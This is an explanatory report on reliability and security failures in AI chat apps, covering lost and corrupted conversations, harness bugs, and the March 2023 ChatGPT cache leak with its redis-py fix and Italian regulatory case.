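# Security and reliability failures in AI products, and what they say about their developers' safety culture

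## The parts of an AI app and the ways each can fail

An AI app is a program through which people use an artificial intelligence model, usually by typing or speaking to it. Two of the best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic. Each runs on a large language model, which produces text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. The product layer is everything between the model and the user, including the app, servers, databases, caches, instructions and settings.

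Many of the failures users see begin in the product layer. Conversations vanish, one person's data appears on another person's screen, or answers get worse with no error message. Outsiders learn of these failures from user complaints, company notices and, more rarely, independent researchers. They depend largely on the company to explain the causes, because only the company has the internal logs, and it chooses how much to publish.

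### From the phone to the model and back

When someone types a question into a chat app on a phone, the app packages the text, marks which conversation it belongs to and sends it over the internet. Errors limited to one kind of device can be a sign of a fault at this step. On December 21, 2025, some Android users got errors for about an hour, according to OpenAI's *Some Android users are experiencing elevated errors while using ChatGPT* (2025). The notice gave no cause, but the pattern suggests a fault in either the Android app or server code that handles only Android requests.

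The service must then identify the user. If the login system fails, users cannot reach the model even when the model itself is working. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), a log of status notices from March 2, located a fault in the login and logout paths. Anthropic at first reported that its API, the channel through which other software calls the model directly, was working as intended. Seventy-six minutes later it reported that some API functions had failed too, so it is worth checking a diagnosis made during an incident against later updates. Login faults can also look like problems with the user's phone. Pingoru's *Elevated conversation and login errors on ChatGPT for iOS and macOS* (2026), an outside site's copy of OpenAI's notices, records "403" errors on iPhones on July 12. A 403 error means that a server refused access, so the fault was not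 in the phones that displayed it.

Next, a server receives the request, gathers what it needs and passes the work to one of the many machines that run the model, but it can pick the wrong machine. In August and early September 2025, Claude's users complained of inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic found three faults in its infrastructure, which spans three hardware platforms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one of them sent some requests to the wrong servers. This kind of fault is hard to notice because a misdirected request may still get an answer.

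The server needs stored information about the user to prepare the request. It looks first in a cache, a fast, temporary copy of data that reduces queries to the main database. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes ChatGPT using a cache for user information in this way. A cache can return the wrong person's data, as happened in March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. It can also fail to return anything, in which case the main database has to handle every query.

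The database stores the app's permanent data. In *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, Zhang (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes one of the company's main database systems. A single primary copy accepts every change, and nearly 50 others serve requests that only read data. When the cache fails, a burst of reads reaches the database at once. Queries slow down, requests time out, and the software retries them, which adds to the load. Zhang writes that several serious incidents followed this pattern and that the loop can degrade all of ChatGPT and the API. To limit this, OpenAI uses a lock so that when many requests find the same cache entry missing, one fetches it from the database while the others wait.

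With this design, if the primary copy goes down, reads can continue while writes fail. In an app that stored its chats this way, a user could open last week's conversation but not save today's.

Anthropic had its own database failure on March 11, 2026, when routine maintenance badly slowed its main application database for almost three hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). Requests on Claude.ai slowed or failed, and new sign-ins to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, did not work. API traffic was unaffected. Anthropic labelled its two-sentence explanation a postmortem, the engineers' term for a written account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, and what will change. The explanation covers what happened and touches on why, but leaves out what will change.

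The request and the user's data then go to the harness, the part of the product layer that determines what text, tools and settings the model receives at each step. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests for tools and determines when to stop. It calls the standing instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The broader meaning is more useful for tracing faults because users can rarely tell whether a fault comes from the instructions or the loop.

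A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message. The input therefore grows with the conversation, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's coding tool. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the harness has to select what to leave out.

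Harnesses also drop material to save time and money, and they can drop too much. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that the harness would clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users noticed repetition and strange tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

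The model then computes which tokens are likely to come next, and the software that runs it selects among them. Faults can occur at this step even if the model itself is unchanged since training. The Decoder reports that in 2025 such faults at Anthropic caused odd characters or broken code in some outputs and made the system choose weaker responses more often than it should have.

Last, the app has to send the answer back, display it and record it. OpenAI's *Some users may experience empty response from ChatGPT in web* (2026) reports that some people using ChatGPT in a web browser got blank replies on April 6, 2026, but again gives no cause. A blank reply is weak evidence of where the answer was lost, because a fault at almost any earlier step could also produce one.

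Recording the answer adds to the app's state, the engineering term for whatever an app must remember between actions, such as a conversation, a draft or a setting. State also includes ChatGPT's "memories", which are notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to another. In an undated series of status notices, OpenAI reported that some users' memories had gone missing, then that it had recovered part of them, and finally that all affected services had recovered. In an earlier notice, OpenAI had warned of gaps for people who created memories during the incident. It is unclear from the final notice whether those memories were restored, because a service can recover without all of its data.

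### Model errors and product failures

A model error is a fault in the answer itself. The simplest kind is a false statement that the product layer delivers unchanged. In its guidance on testing AI agents (models that take actions as well as write replies), Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with a message that the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. If none exists, and every tool worked and reported correctly, the model has made an error.

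A product failure happens when the system around the model loses, leaks or degrades an answer. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI was investigating errors in ChatGPT and warned, in *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026), that some voice conversations might not save to the user's history. This could happen even if the model's replies were excellent, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

Model faults and harness faults can look the same to a user. The Claude Code bug made the model seem less capable, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the fault was in the harness, not the models. His conclusion is an informed outsider's reading of Anthropic's account, not a separate investigation. Anthropic reported that the API was unaffected. When the same model does well through the API and badly in the app, that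 suggests the problem is in something the app adds. This evidence is limited because the API runs on its own servers, which can also fail.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Among severe incidents with a detailed analysis on file, it attributed 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to the way customers used the service and 12.7% to operators' mistakes. None of these categories covers a model giving wrong answers, partly because of what companies count as an incident. On-call engineers get an alert when a service breaks, but seldom when a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

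*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who run openly available models on their own machines. The researchers traced 45.7% of the failures to the software and hardware environment and another 25.4% to users' settings. Crashes made up 61.1% of the symptoms. These users had to assemble their own product layer, so the shares do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers found the cases by searching for words such as "error", "bug" and "crash", which probably favours breakdowns over bad answers. Both studies support the conclusion that a great deal can go wrong around a model that is working as its developer intended, but neither gives the proportion of bad experiences in consumer apps that come from the product layer.

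### What a secure and reliable app protects

Security engineers traditionally sort failures by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see a piece of data; the leak of conversation titles in March 2023 violated it. Integrity means that data stays correct, complete and attached to the right owner. Data corruption is a loss of integrity, as when a conversation comes back with half its messages missing. Availability means that the service works when people need it; Claude.ai did not work for much of the afternoon of March 11, 2026 (UTC).

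One fault can damage several of these at once. If a server attaches a record to the wrong account, integrity has failed, and confidentiality fails too as soon as the account holder opens the record. An operator who then takes the service offline gives up availability to protect the other two.

AI products have a fourth kind of failure, silent loss of quality. The service responds and the user's data stays private and complete, but the answers get worse. Engineers call a decline in quality after a change a regression. In most software, a regression shows up as a wrong total or a button that doesn't work, which a test can catch. But a language model can give many acceptable answers to one question, and their quality varies even when nothing has changed. Anthropic wrote that the first complaints about Claude Code in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

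In the Microsoft records, Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of the severe incidents as "invalid inference", meaning that the system returned a bad result without raising an error. Most of these were drops in response quality, and the rest were malfunctions of the harmful-content filters. Across the wider set of incidents, people rather than automatic monitors noticed 38.3% of the problems in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the gap may be because the AI services were new, since nearly half were still in development or preview.

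Quality can drop without a bug. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and its own tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users complained that the tool felt less capable, and on April 7 the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. The loss was "silent" only in the sense that no request failed. Unlike with a leaked credit card number, whether this counts as a failure depends on how one weighs speed against quality.

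### Two claims about developers

People who follow these incidents often draw two separate conclusions from them. The first is that product quality lags behind model capability, so companies whose models solve hard problems release apps that fail at ordinary tasks such as saving a conversation. The second is that this lag shows how a developer treats safety, including the dangers that more powerful models may bring.

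The second claim depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when no rule dictates what to do. It shows, for instance, in whether staff report a near miss that nobody else noticed, or whether managers delay a launch over a warning they cannot yet explain.

A list of incidents is not enough to show even that a lag exists. Zhang reports that OpenAI's PostgreSQL system achieves "five-nines" (99.999%) availability, which would allow a little over five minutes of downtime a year. That figure comes from a company engineer and covers only one component, and users can lose a conversation while the database is working normally. Still, it suggests that engineering is not weak throughout the product layer. A fair test would compare whole apps over the same period and by the same measure.

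Even if the lag is real, it could have causes unrelated to attitudes to safety. The load on OpenAI's PostgreSQL system grew more than tenfold in a year, and the system's only incident of the highest severity in twelve months came when a new image feature drew over 100 million sign-ups within a week. Growth on that scale would strain even a careful company's app. The engineers who keep chat histories intact may also work under different managers from the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

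Bugs in an app are therefore evidence about safety culture only to the extent that careless developers produce them more often than careful ones do. They might, if the same deadlines and tolerance for unfinished work affect both the app and the safety of its models. But a developer could also run a reliable app and pay little attention to what its models might help someone do.

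## Diagnosing lost and corrupted conversations

When a conversation vanishes, the company may have destroyed the text, or the text may still be in the database while the app fails to list it. How much this counts against the developer depends on which happened, but both look the same to the user. A few checks can often tell them apart, though interpreting the results takes some knowledge of how an app stores a chat.

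### How an app stores a chat

A chat looks like a list on screen, but ChatGPT's data export, an archive that users can request of their own data, stores it as a tree. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the guide to a tool that converts these files, describes each message as a node with a link to its parent, the message before it. The first node, the root, has no parent and no text. A pointer called the "current node" marks the last message of the version on display.

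Editing a message creates a branch. Suppose a chat consists of question A, answer B, question C and answer D, and the user rewrites C. The app keeps C and adds a new question, C2, whose parent is also B. The model's new answer, D2, follows C2, and the current node moves to D2. To display the chat, the app starts at D2 and follows the links back through C2, B and A. C and D still exist, but they are no longer on that path.

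A script in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, rebuilds exported chats this way. If a message in the middle is missing, the script stops at the gap and returns only the later messages, without a warning. A stricter program might fail to open the chat. One missing record can therefore look like the loss of a long conversation. OpenAI's servers may arrange chats differently from its export, although ChatGPT's error messages also mention a "conversation tree".

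Apps usually keep several copies of each conversation. The main copy is on the server, and each phone, laptop and browser tab that has opened the chat holds its own, which may be out of date. The sidebar's list of chats and the search index are often separate records. Any of these copies or records can fail while the others work.

### What each check can establish

Opening the chat on another device or in a web browser tests whether the fault is confined to one copy. If the chat appears there, the server almost certainly has it. If it is missing everywhere, the fault is probably on the server, but the text may still exist.

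OpenAI advises users with ChatGPT errors to refresh the page, restart the app and try another browser or device. Anyone who can still see the affected messages on one screen should copy them elsewhere first, because a refresh can replace the only remaining copy with an older version from the server.

A chat missing from the ChatGPT sidebar may still appear in the user's data export. Epoch AI, a research group with a tool for analysing ChatGPT use, explains that users can request the export under "Data controls" in the settings and that OpenAI emails a link within a few minutes to a few hours. The chats are in a file called conversations.json, which OpenAI splits into several files for large accounts, so it is best to search all of them for a phrase from the missing chat. A match proves that OpenAI still had the text when it made the export. If the search finds nothing, OpenAI may still have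 the chat, since the export can leave out a damaged one.

A company's status page can show whether other people have the same problem, but the titles of its notices can be vague. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Chats Went Missing in an Outage*, reported that ChatGPT histories went blank on December 1, 2026, in the fourth incident affecting conversations in 29 hours. OpenAI applied a fix within 14 minutes and had not reported any lost chats. IsAIDownNow, an outside tracker, lists what appears to be the same outage in *ChatGPT problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) under OpenAI's title, "Elevated errors with ChatGPT conversations". Someone looking for a notice about missing history could easily have overlooked it, so the time of a notice is a better guide than its title.

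### Display faults

In a display fault, the data exists but the app does not show it. The sidebar is empty or incomplete, but the user can still find the chat through search, a direct link or another device. In *ChatGPT chat history disappears*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one user could find the missing chats by searching for their names. A second user saw only the latest 20 chats in the Mac app but all of them in the web app.

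Claude has had display faults too. On April 2, 2026, its sidebar left out voice conversations. IsDown's *Voice conversations not shown in Claude.ai sidebar* (2026), a third-party copy of Anthropic's notice, records that Anthropic had identified the problem but gives no cause. In July 2025, some old Claude chats appeared to have been updated recently, which scrambled the order of the list for about 18 hours, according to IsDown's *Claude.ai chats appearing out of chronological order* (2025). A user who expected to find yesterday's chat at the top could easily have thought it was gone.

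Branching can also make a conversation look lost. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, wthrhonda211 described editing an old ChatGPT message and seeing more than 300 later messages disappear, although search still found them. A reply explained that the edit had started a new branch and that a small "2/2" control beside the message would switch back to the old one. Another user had the same problem, but the control stopped appearing partway through the chat. This user first thought that the export held only the final version, then found the missing parts in conversations.json. The export showed that the text had survived, even though the user couldn't reach it in the app. Search results alone were weaker evidence, because a search index can retain text that the main database has lost.

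Login trouble can also leave a sidebar empty. On April 6, 2026, Claude.ai had login errors for an hour and a half. According to an AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026), some users reported losing entire chat histories. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026) acknowledges that the incident affected some conversations but does not mention lost histories. The summary does not identify the users or link to their reports, so it only justifies looking further.

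### Failed synchronisation

Synchronisation fails when a device does not send its new messages to the server or does not fetch messages sent from other devices. The usual sign is that one device is missing the end of a chat that another device shows in full. In *Persistent Data Loss When Switching Across Devices*, a ChatGPT user reported losing the last 30 minutes of a conversation after changing both device and model. Restarting the apps did not restore the messages. The user suspected a badly configured database but could not inspect it.

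If a message never reached the server, the export cannot contain it, and the only copy may be on the device where the user wrote it. The same is true of an unsent draft, unless the app uploads drafts as people type.

The status page is more useful here than for most other faults, because companies sometimes warn that data may not be saved. An undated OpenAI notice warned of interrupted responses and said that "some conversation turns may not be saved". If such a notice covers the hours in question, a failed save is the most likely explanation. The wording is not always so clear. *Degraded Performance in ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that for 2 hours and 40 minutes on December 17, 2024, some voice conversations did not appear in users' histories. OpenAI said the service had recovered, but did not say whether those conversations later appeared.

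### Damaged trees

A conversation tree is damaged when a message, a link or the pointer is missing or inconsistent with the rest, so the app cannot determine what to display. The user typically gets an error message for that one chat, on every device.

After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a user posted the full text of one such error in *Conversation Corruption Error Breaking Projects After Update to ChatGPT 5 (Mac App)*. It included the code "conversation_tree_corrupt" and advice to start a new conversation. The user could not delete the affected chat, move it out of its project (a folder of related chats), or open the chats listed after it. Others reported the same problem, including one on an iPad.

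One participant noticed that the web app listed the project's chats only as far as the corrupt one. An updated Mac app listed them all and failed to load only the corrupt chat. So there were probably two faults, a damaged chat and a web app list that stopped loading when it reached that chat. The other chats were intact but hidden, and the participant rescued them by moving them one at a time into a new project.

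OpenAI's support team replied that the GPT-5 launch had brought "higher-than-usual demand". Heavy load could interrupt a save halfway and leave a tree incomplete, but the team did not say this had happened. Most of the reply would have suited any complaint about slow service that week. The first user instead suspected a feature that connects ChatGPT to a programming tool. Nobody in the thread confirmed either explanation.

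The export is least reliable for this kind of fault. In *Unable to load conversation, error*, a user with a similar error, "conversation_tree_inconsistent", requested an export and received the conversations before and after the broken one, but not the broken one. An export program that skips any chat it cannot read would produce this result even if nearly every message had survived.

Some errors suggest a fault in a chat's access record rather than its text. In *Branching can make my own conversations inaccessible with a permission error*, a user reported that ChatGPT refused to open a branch of their own conversation and suggested asking the owner for a link. The refusal appeared in both the Android app and a phone's web browser, so a fault in the app alone could not explain it. The server may have failed to record who owned the new branch.

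### Overwritten copies and lost updates

An app can also destroy messages while every part of it appears to work. One common form is the lost update, in which two devices start from the same version of a chat and the second to save overwrites what the first added. The following example illustrates the general fault and is not a diagnosis of ChatGPT or any other named app.

Suppose a phone and a laptop both load version 7 of a 40-message chat. Each device saves by sending the server its whole copy.

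| Step | Server without a version check | Server with a version check |
|---|---|---|
| The phone adds a question and its answer, then saves | Stores version 8, with 42 messages | Stores version 8, with 42 messages |
| The laptop, still on version 7, adds a different question and answer, then saves | Stores the laptop's copy as version 9, with 42 messages; the phone's two are gone | Refuses, because the laptop started from version 7 and the latest is 8 |
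| The laptop loads version 8, adds its two messages again and saves | Never happens, because the laptop got no error | Stores version 9, with 44 messages |

With a version check, each save includes the number of the version the device started from, and the server accepts the save only if that number is still the latest. The server has to compare the numbers and store the new copy in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two saves arriving together could both pass the check before either is stored. The app also has to keep the laptop's text if the server rejects the save, or the user loses that text instead. Storing the chat as a tree makes the repair easier because the laptop's question can become a second branch from message 40, which preserves the work from both devices. An app can avoid much of the danger by sending only the new messages instead of the whole chat.

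In an app with this fault, recent messages disappear and an older version of the chat replaces them, usually without an error. Every device shows the older version once it reloads, and the export contains the older version too. A device that has not yet reloaded may still have the missing messages.

One complaint from late 2025 fits this pattern. In *Server-side Rollback Loop*, a ChatGPT user reported that between November 26 and December 9, more than ten conversations went back to versions from early September each time a new message was sent. A stale cache would look the same to the user, because the server would keep sending an old copy even though the newer messages were still in the database. An export might have shown whether the messages were missing from the database, but the user could not export the chats. The user blamed a group of servers in the Netherlands, but this is a guess,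 since users cannot see the servers.

### Deleted and hidden data

A chat is deleted, in the strict sense, when its text is no longer in the app's live database. It then doesn't appear in search, in the export, or on any device after reloading. A damaged chat can also be missing from an export, so only the company can confirm a deletion, and it may still be able to restore the text from a backup.

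Some chats are missing by design. The University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* explains that Gemini does not save "temporary" chats and that users lose access to them when they leave.

The clearest company account of vanished chats in 2026 also concerned Gemini. In February many users found their sidebars empty. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, collected complaints, including one from a person who had lost about a year of chats. Another user noticed that old prompts still appeared in My Activity, Google's log of users' activity across its services. PiunikaWeb inferred that the data was still on Google's servers and that the app was failing to load it. A user in *My chats with gemini have disappeared*, a thread on Google's developer forum, had also found their old prompts in My Activity.

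The inference was only partly right. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026), an internal job had deleted valid conversation metadata, which is data about the chats rather than their text. The sidebar could no longer list the chats, although their prompts and answers remained in My Activity. Google found and stopped the job within 19 hours of the start of the incident on February 18, but didn't finish restoring the metadata from backups until February 22. In the meantime, My Activity was a poor substitute for the sidebar because it showed one prompt at a time rather than whole conversations.

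Google called this an initial analysis and did not explain why the job had selected valid records. The analysis is still more informative than the OpenAI and Anthropic notices about missing chats, which give no cause. It covers only the February incident, but PiunikaWeb found nearly identical complaints from August, September and November 2025.

Hidden data can also be a problem when users wanted it deleted. In *Google intentionally uses a “Delete” function that does not delete anything*, one user alleged that the "Delete" button in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, only hid chats, and that a direct link still opened them after 30 days. Others could test this by keeping a chat's link, deleting the chat and trying the link later. If the allegation is correct, the harm is to confidentiality, because the text still exists.

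### The ChatGPT complaints of 2025

Several ChatGPT users described losses in 2025 that they were sure were permanent. *Critical Bug Report* says that eight chats had been rolling back since an update on August 18, with new entries vanishing after 20 to 30 minutes. The post calls this "a server-side data loss bug" and rules out a display error, but the error messages it lists, such as "Network connection lost" and "Content loading failed", would also fit messages that never reached the server or text that the app could not fetch. The post also complains that chats "forget" everything. That can happen when the stored text is complete but the harness leaves part of it out of the model's input, much as Claude Code dropped the model's earlier reasoning in 2026.

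Another user reported in *Audio Chat Causes Entire Chat History Loss & Model Switch Restriction* that starting a voice chat inside an existing conversation had replaced the earlier text. Only the user's first message remained, followed by transcripts of ChatGPT's spoken replies. The loss appeared on both an iPhone and the web, and reinstalling the app did not help, so a fault in one device's copy is unlikely. The voice chat may have started a new branch near the root and left the older text on another branch. The export could have confirmed this. The user gave conflicting dates for the problem, placing it both from February 2025 onward and after the release of GPT-5, which came six months later.

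A third complaint, *ChatGPT — Global Reset Bug* (2025), describes chats that reset after every message from November 19. It gives two starting times, about three and a half hours apart, and reports that OpenAI's status page showed all systems as operational. If so, OpenAI may have missed the fault, or the fault may have affected too few people to prompt a notice. A reply pointed out that the ChatGPT team does not monitor that forum, so silence there does not mean that OpenAI ignored the problem. The complaint also describes months of scripted answers from customer support, which are more relevant to how the company treats such reports.

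Some of these posts are worded so similarly that one person may have written several of them. The posts are evidence that people complained, but they don't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had the problem, and the posters' explanations of the cause are guesses.

OpenAI's notices from the same period confirm problems with loading conversations, but they don't establish what happened in these cases. IsDown's *Some User May Experience Issues Loading Conversation History* (2025) records an incident of about six hours on December 24. OpenAI's *Some ChatGPT users may be experiencing issues with loading conversations* (2026) records a shorter one on February 7, 2026, which OpenAI fixed the same morning. Neither notice gives a cause.

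In another notice, OpenAI acknowledged that many users could not see their conversation history and assured them that "No data has been lost". It restored the histories gradually and told anyone still missing theirs to log out and back in. The notice is undated, so it is not evidence for or against any of the complaints above. OpenAI gave the assurance before it had finished restoring the histories, and nobody outside the company could check it. Sometimes history is not fully restored, as in March 2023, when ChatGPT users lost some hours of it.

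Saved memories went missing as well. OpenAI reported their partial recovery in notices dated November 6 and 7, 2025, according to a copy that a user pasted into *Critical: ChatGPT Data Loss*. IsDown's *Issues with ChatGPT Memory* (2025) confirms the starting date. The incident lasted about 22 hours. Half an hour before declaring a full recovery, OpenAI announced that it had identified the root cause, but it did not publish it.

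In the same thread, participants disagreed about whether an export had preserved one user's chats. The user had lost three months of history, including medical research, and wrote that OpenAI's automated support had blamed "sync errors" and called the data unrecoverable. Another participant repeatedly insisted that the text was in the export, without having seen the file. When the user opened it, the titles appeared but the conversations looked blank. Either the text was gone or the program used to open the file did not display it, and nobody in the thread searched the raw file for a remembered phrase to find out.

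## Tracing a leak between users: ChatGPT in March 2023

A leak that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other users' conversations came to light on Monday, March 20, 2023. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published a postmortem that Friday. The leak later became the starting point of an argument about the company's safety culture. Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's explanation because the faulty code was open source, and anyone can read and run it.

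### How one user's data reached another

ChatGPT cached user information in Redis, a widely used program that holds data in memory. OpenAI's Python servers connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library.

Opening a new network connection for every request would be slow, so redis-py keeps a shared pool of open ones. To read from the cache, a server takes a connection from the pool, sends a request, reads the reply and puts the connection back. The next request to use that connection may be for a different user. OpenAI's servers handled many users at once with Asyncio, a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply.

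According to OpenAI, each connection behaves like two queues, one for outgoing requests and one for incoming replies. The replies arrive in the same order as the requests but have no label showing which request they answer, so the server sends a request and treats the next reply as the answer.

This works only if the server collects every reply. The server sometimes cancels a request, for instance because the user has closed the page or the reply is taking too long. If it cancels after sending the request but before reading the reply, Redis still replies, and the unread reply stays on the connection. The library put such connections back in the pool when it should have discarded them.

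Suppose Ruth opens ChatGPT and closes the page a moment later, and the server then uses the same connection for Omar.

| What the server does | What it reads from the connection | What is left on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Requests Ruth's chat titles, then cancels | Nothing | Ruth's titles |
| Requests Omar's chat titles | Ruth's titles, which it shows to Omar | Omar's titles |
| Requests a third user's subscription details | Omar's titles, which cause an error | The third user's subscription details |

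One cancellation can therefore affect several later requests, because every reply is now one place behind.

The last row shows why most of these mix-ups did not expose anything. The server's code expected subscription details and could not use a list of titles instead, so the request failed and the user had to try again. Omar's request went through because Ruth's titles were the type of data the code expected, and the code could not detect that they belonged to someone else. Requests that nearly everyone makes, such as the one for the sidebar, would have received data of the expected type most often, which may be why users noticed the titles first.

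### The server change on March 20

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI changed its server in a way that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests. It has not explained what the change was or why it had this effect. The library already contained the fault, but the change made the fault much more likely to cause harm.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an app makes 100 million cache requests a day and the server cancels one in a million of them at the wrong moment, leaving 100 stray replies. If one in twenty has the type that the next request expects, the app leaks data five times a day, counting only the first wrong reply each time. Five confused users among millions are easy to miss. If a change makes these cancellations a hundred times as common, the same library causes 500 leaks a day. OpenAI acknowledged that some payment details might have leaked before March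 20, although it had not confirmed any cases.

*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, records that a user reported a fault to OpenAI at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours after the change. This is the earliest warning on record, and the exposure continued until about 10 a.m. Most stray replies caused server errors, so an alarm on the error rate might have alerted OpenAI sooner, but neither the postmortem nor the decision mentions one.

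The decision describes a different cause, a configuration problem in the systems that distribute traffic among OpenAI's machines. Faulty lines of code, it says, duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and sent them to other users' queues. Read literally, this would mean that ChatGPT's answers had leaked, which OpenAI never reported. But in assessing how serious the incident was, the decision attributes the leak to a bug in an open-source library.

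OpenAI's explanation is the better supported of the two. Programmers can reproduce the library fault by cancelling a request at the right moment, which causes the next request to receive the cancelled one's reply. This confirms that the fault is real, but not that it caused everything users saw on March 20.

### What leaked

Besides the chat titles, the postmortem lists two kinds of data that may have leaked. The first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. Some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, may have had payment details exposed, including their name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of their card number. Full card numbers did not leak.

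Payment details could reach the wrong person in two ways. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong users, leaving the type and last four digits of someone else's card in their inboxes. A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. might also have seen another active subscriber's details.

OpenAI estimated that up to 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during those nine hours may have had their payment details exposed. It believed that the number whose data someone else saw was "extremely low", but gave no comparable figure for chat titles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "a small percentage of users" could see other people's titles, according to a Security Affairs report (Paganini, 2023). The Garante nevertheless concluded that the incident had affected only a small share of paying users. That fits the payment data, but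 OpenAI had not said that the leak of titles was limited to subscribers.

The incident also cost users a few hours of chat history, and the postmortem does not explain why OpenAI did not restore them.

### The ownership check and the other repairs

OpenAI's most important repair was a new check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The company did not publish the design, but such a check usually works by storing the owner's account number with each record. In the example, Ruth's titles would carry Ruth's number. The server would compare that number with Omar's before showing him the titles. Because the numbers differ, it would discard her titles and fetch his from the main database.

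The check protects users even if nobody knows why the wrong record arrived. It would stop a stray reply from redis-py or a mix-up caused by a future bug in another component. This is an example of a security mindset, the habit of assuming that parts will fail or be attacked and designing the whole system to survive it.

An ownership check can fail too, either because the record has the wrong owner's number or because the server has misidentified the user. If the server looked up Omar's login through the same faulty connection and received Ruth's, it would treat him as Ruth, and her data would pass the check.

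OpenAI listed five other measures:

- It tested the fix for the library extensively.
- It searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right users.
- It combined several sources of data to identify the people affected, so that it could notify them.
- It improved its logging to show when such a mix-up occurs and to confirm that the mix-ups had stopped.
- It made its Redis cluster larger and more robust, to reduce connection errors under extreme load.

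The last measure makes the conditions for a leak less common, and the ownership check limits the harm when those conditions still occur. The list includes no change to how OpenAI tests or releases server updates, although one of those updates set off the leak.

### The dispute over the library fix

On March 22, Altman wrote that a fix for the library was out and that OpenAI had just finished validating it. Two days later, the postmortem also described the bug as fixed. But the first repair, in redis-py 4.5.3, covered only pipeline operations, in which a program sends several commands together and then collects the replies. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, version 4.5.3 could still give one user's data to another if a program cancelled an ordinary command at the wrong moment. Version 4.5.4 fixed this flaw.

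The public records were inconsistent about whether this remaining problem was part of the original one. A bug report from Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, preserves the early wording of two entries in the international catalogue of software flaws. The entry for the original flaw, CVE-2023-28858, described the remaining problem as "a separate vulnerability", but the remaining problem's own entry, CVE-2023-28859, attributed it to "an incomplete fix".

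Later versions of the entries omit both phrases. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) notes that the first releases changed pipeline operations and refers readers to the other entry for leaks across Asyncio connections in general. It rates the original flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity. *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the remaining flaw 6.5.

It is fairer to call the fix in redis-py 4.5.3 incomplete. Both problems came from leaving a connection open with an unread reply on it, and anyone who upgraded no further than 4.5.3 was still at risk. Whether ChatGPT was still leaking data depends on which commands it used and whether OpenAI had added its own protection, and the new ownership check should have caught many of the remaining errors. But OpenAI's statement that the bug appeared only in redis-py's cluster code was too narrow, since the catalogue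 entries don't limit it to that code.

The repair in version 4.5.4 let a cancelled command finish reading its reply before the cancellation took effect. One contributor objected that this could leave a program stuck waiting, and version 4.5.5 instead closed the connection, which discards any reply left on it.

OpenAI later described the bug to the Garante as previously unknown. The company may not have known about it, but a developer had reported it on redis-py's public issue tracker on March 17, three days before the leak.

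### The Italian case

Press reports of the leak prompted the Garante to investigate. On March 30, 2023, it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. On April 11, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. These covered matters such as privacy notices, users' right to object to training on their data, age checks and a public information campaign, but not the cache or any other cause of the leak.

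The part of the case about the leak concerned whom OpenAI had told. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a data breach to the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish regulator on March 23, within the deadline, and included the number of people potentially affected in each country. It was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland and assumed the Irish regulator would pass the report on.

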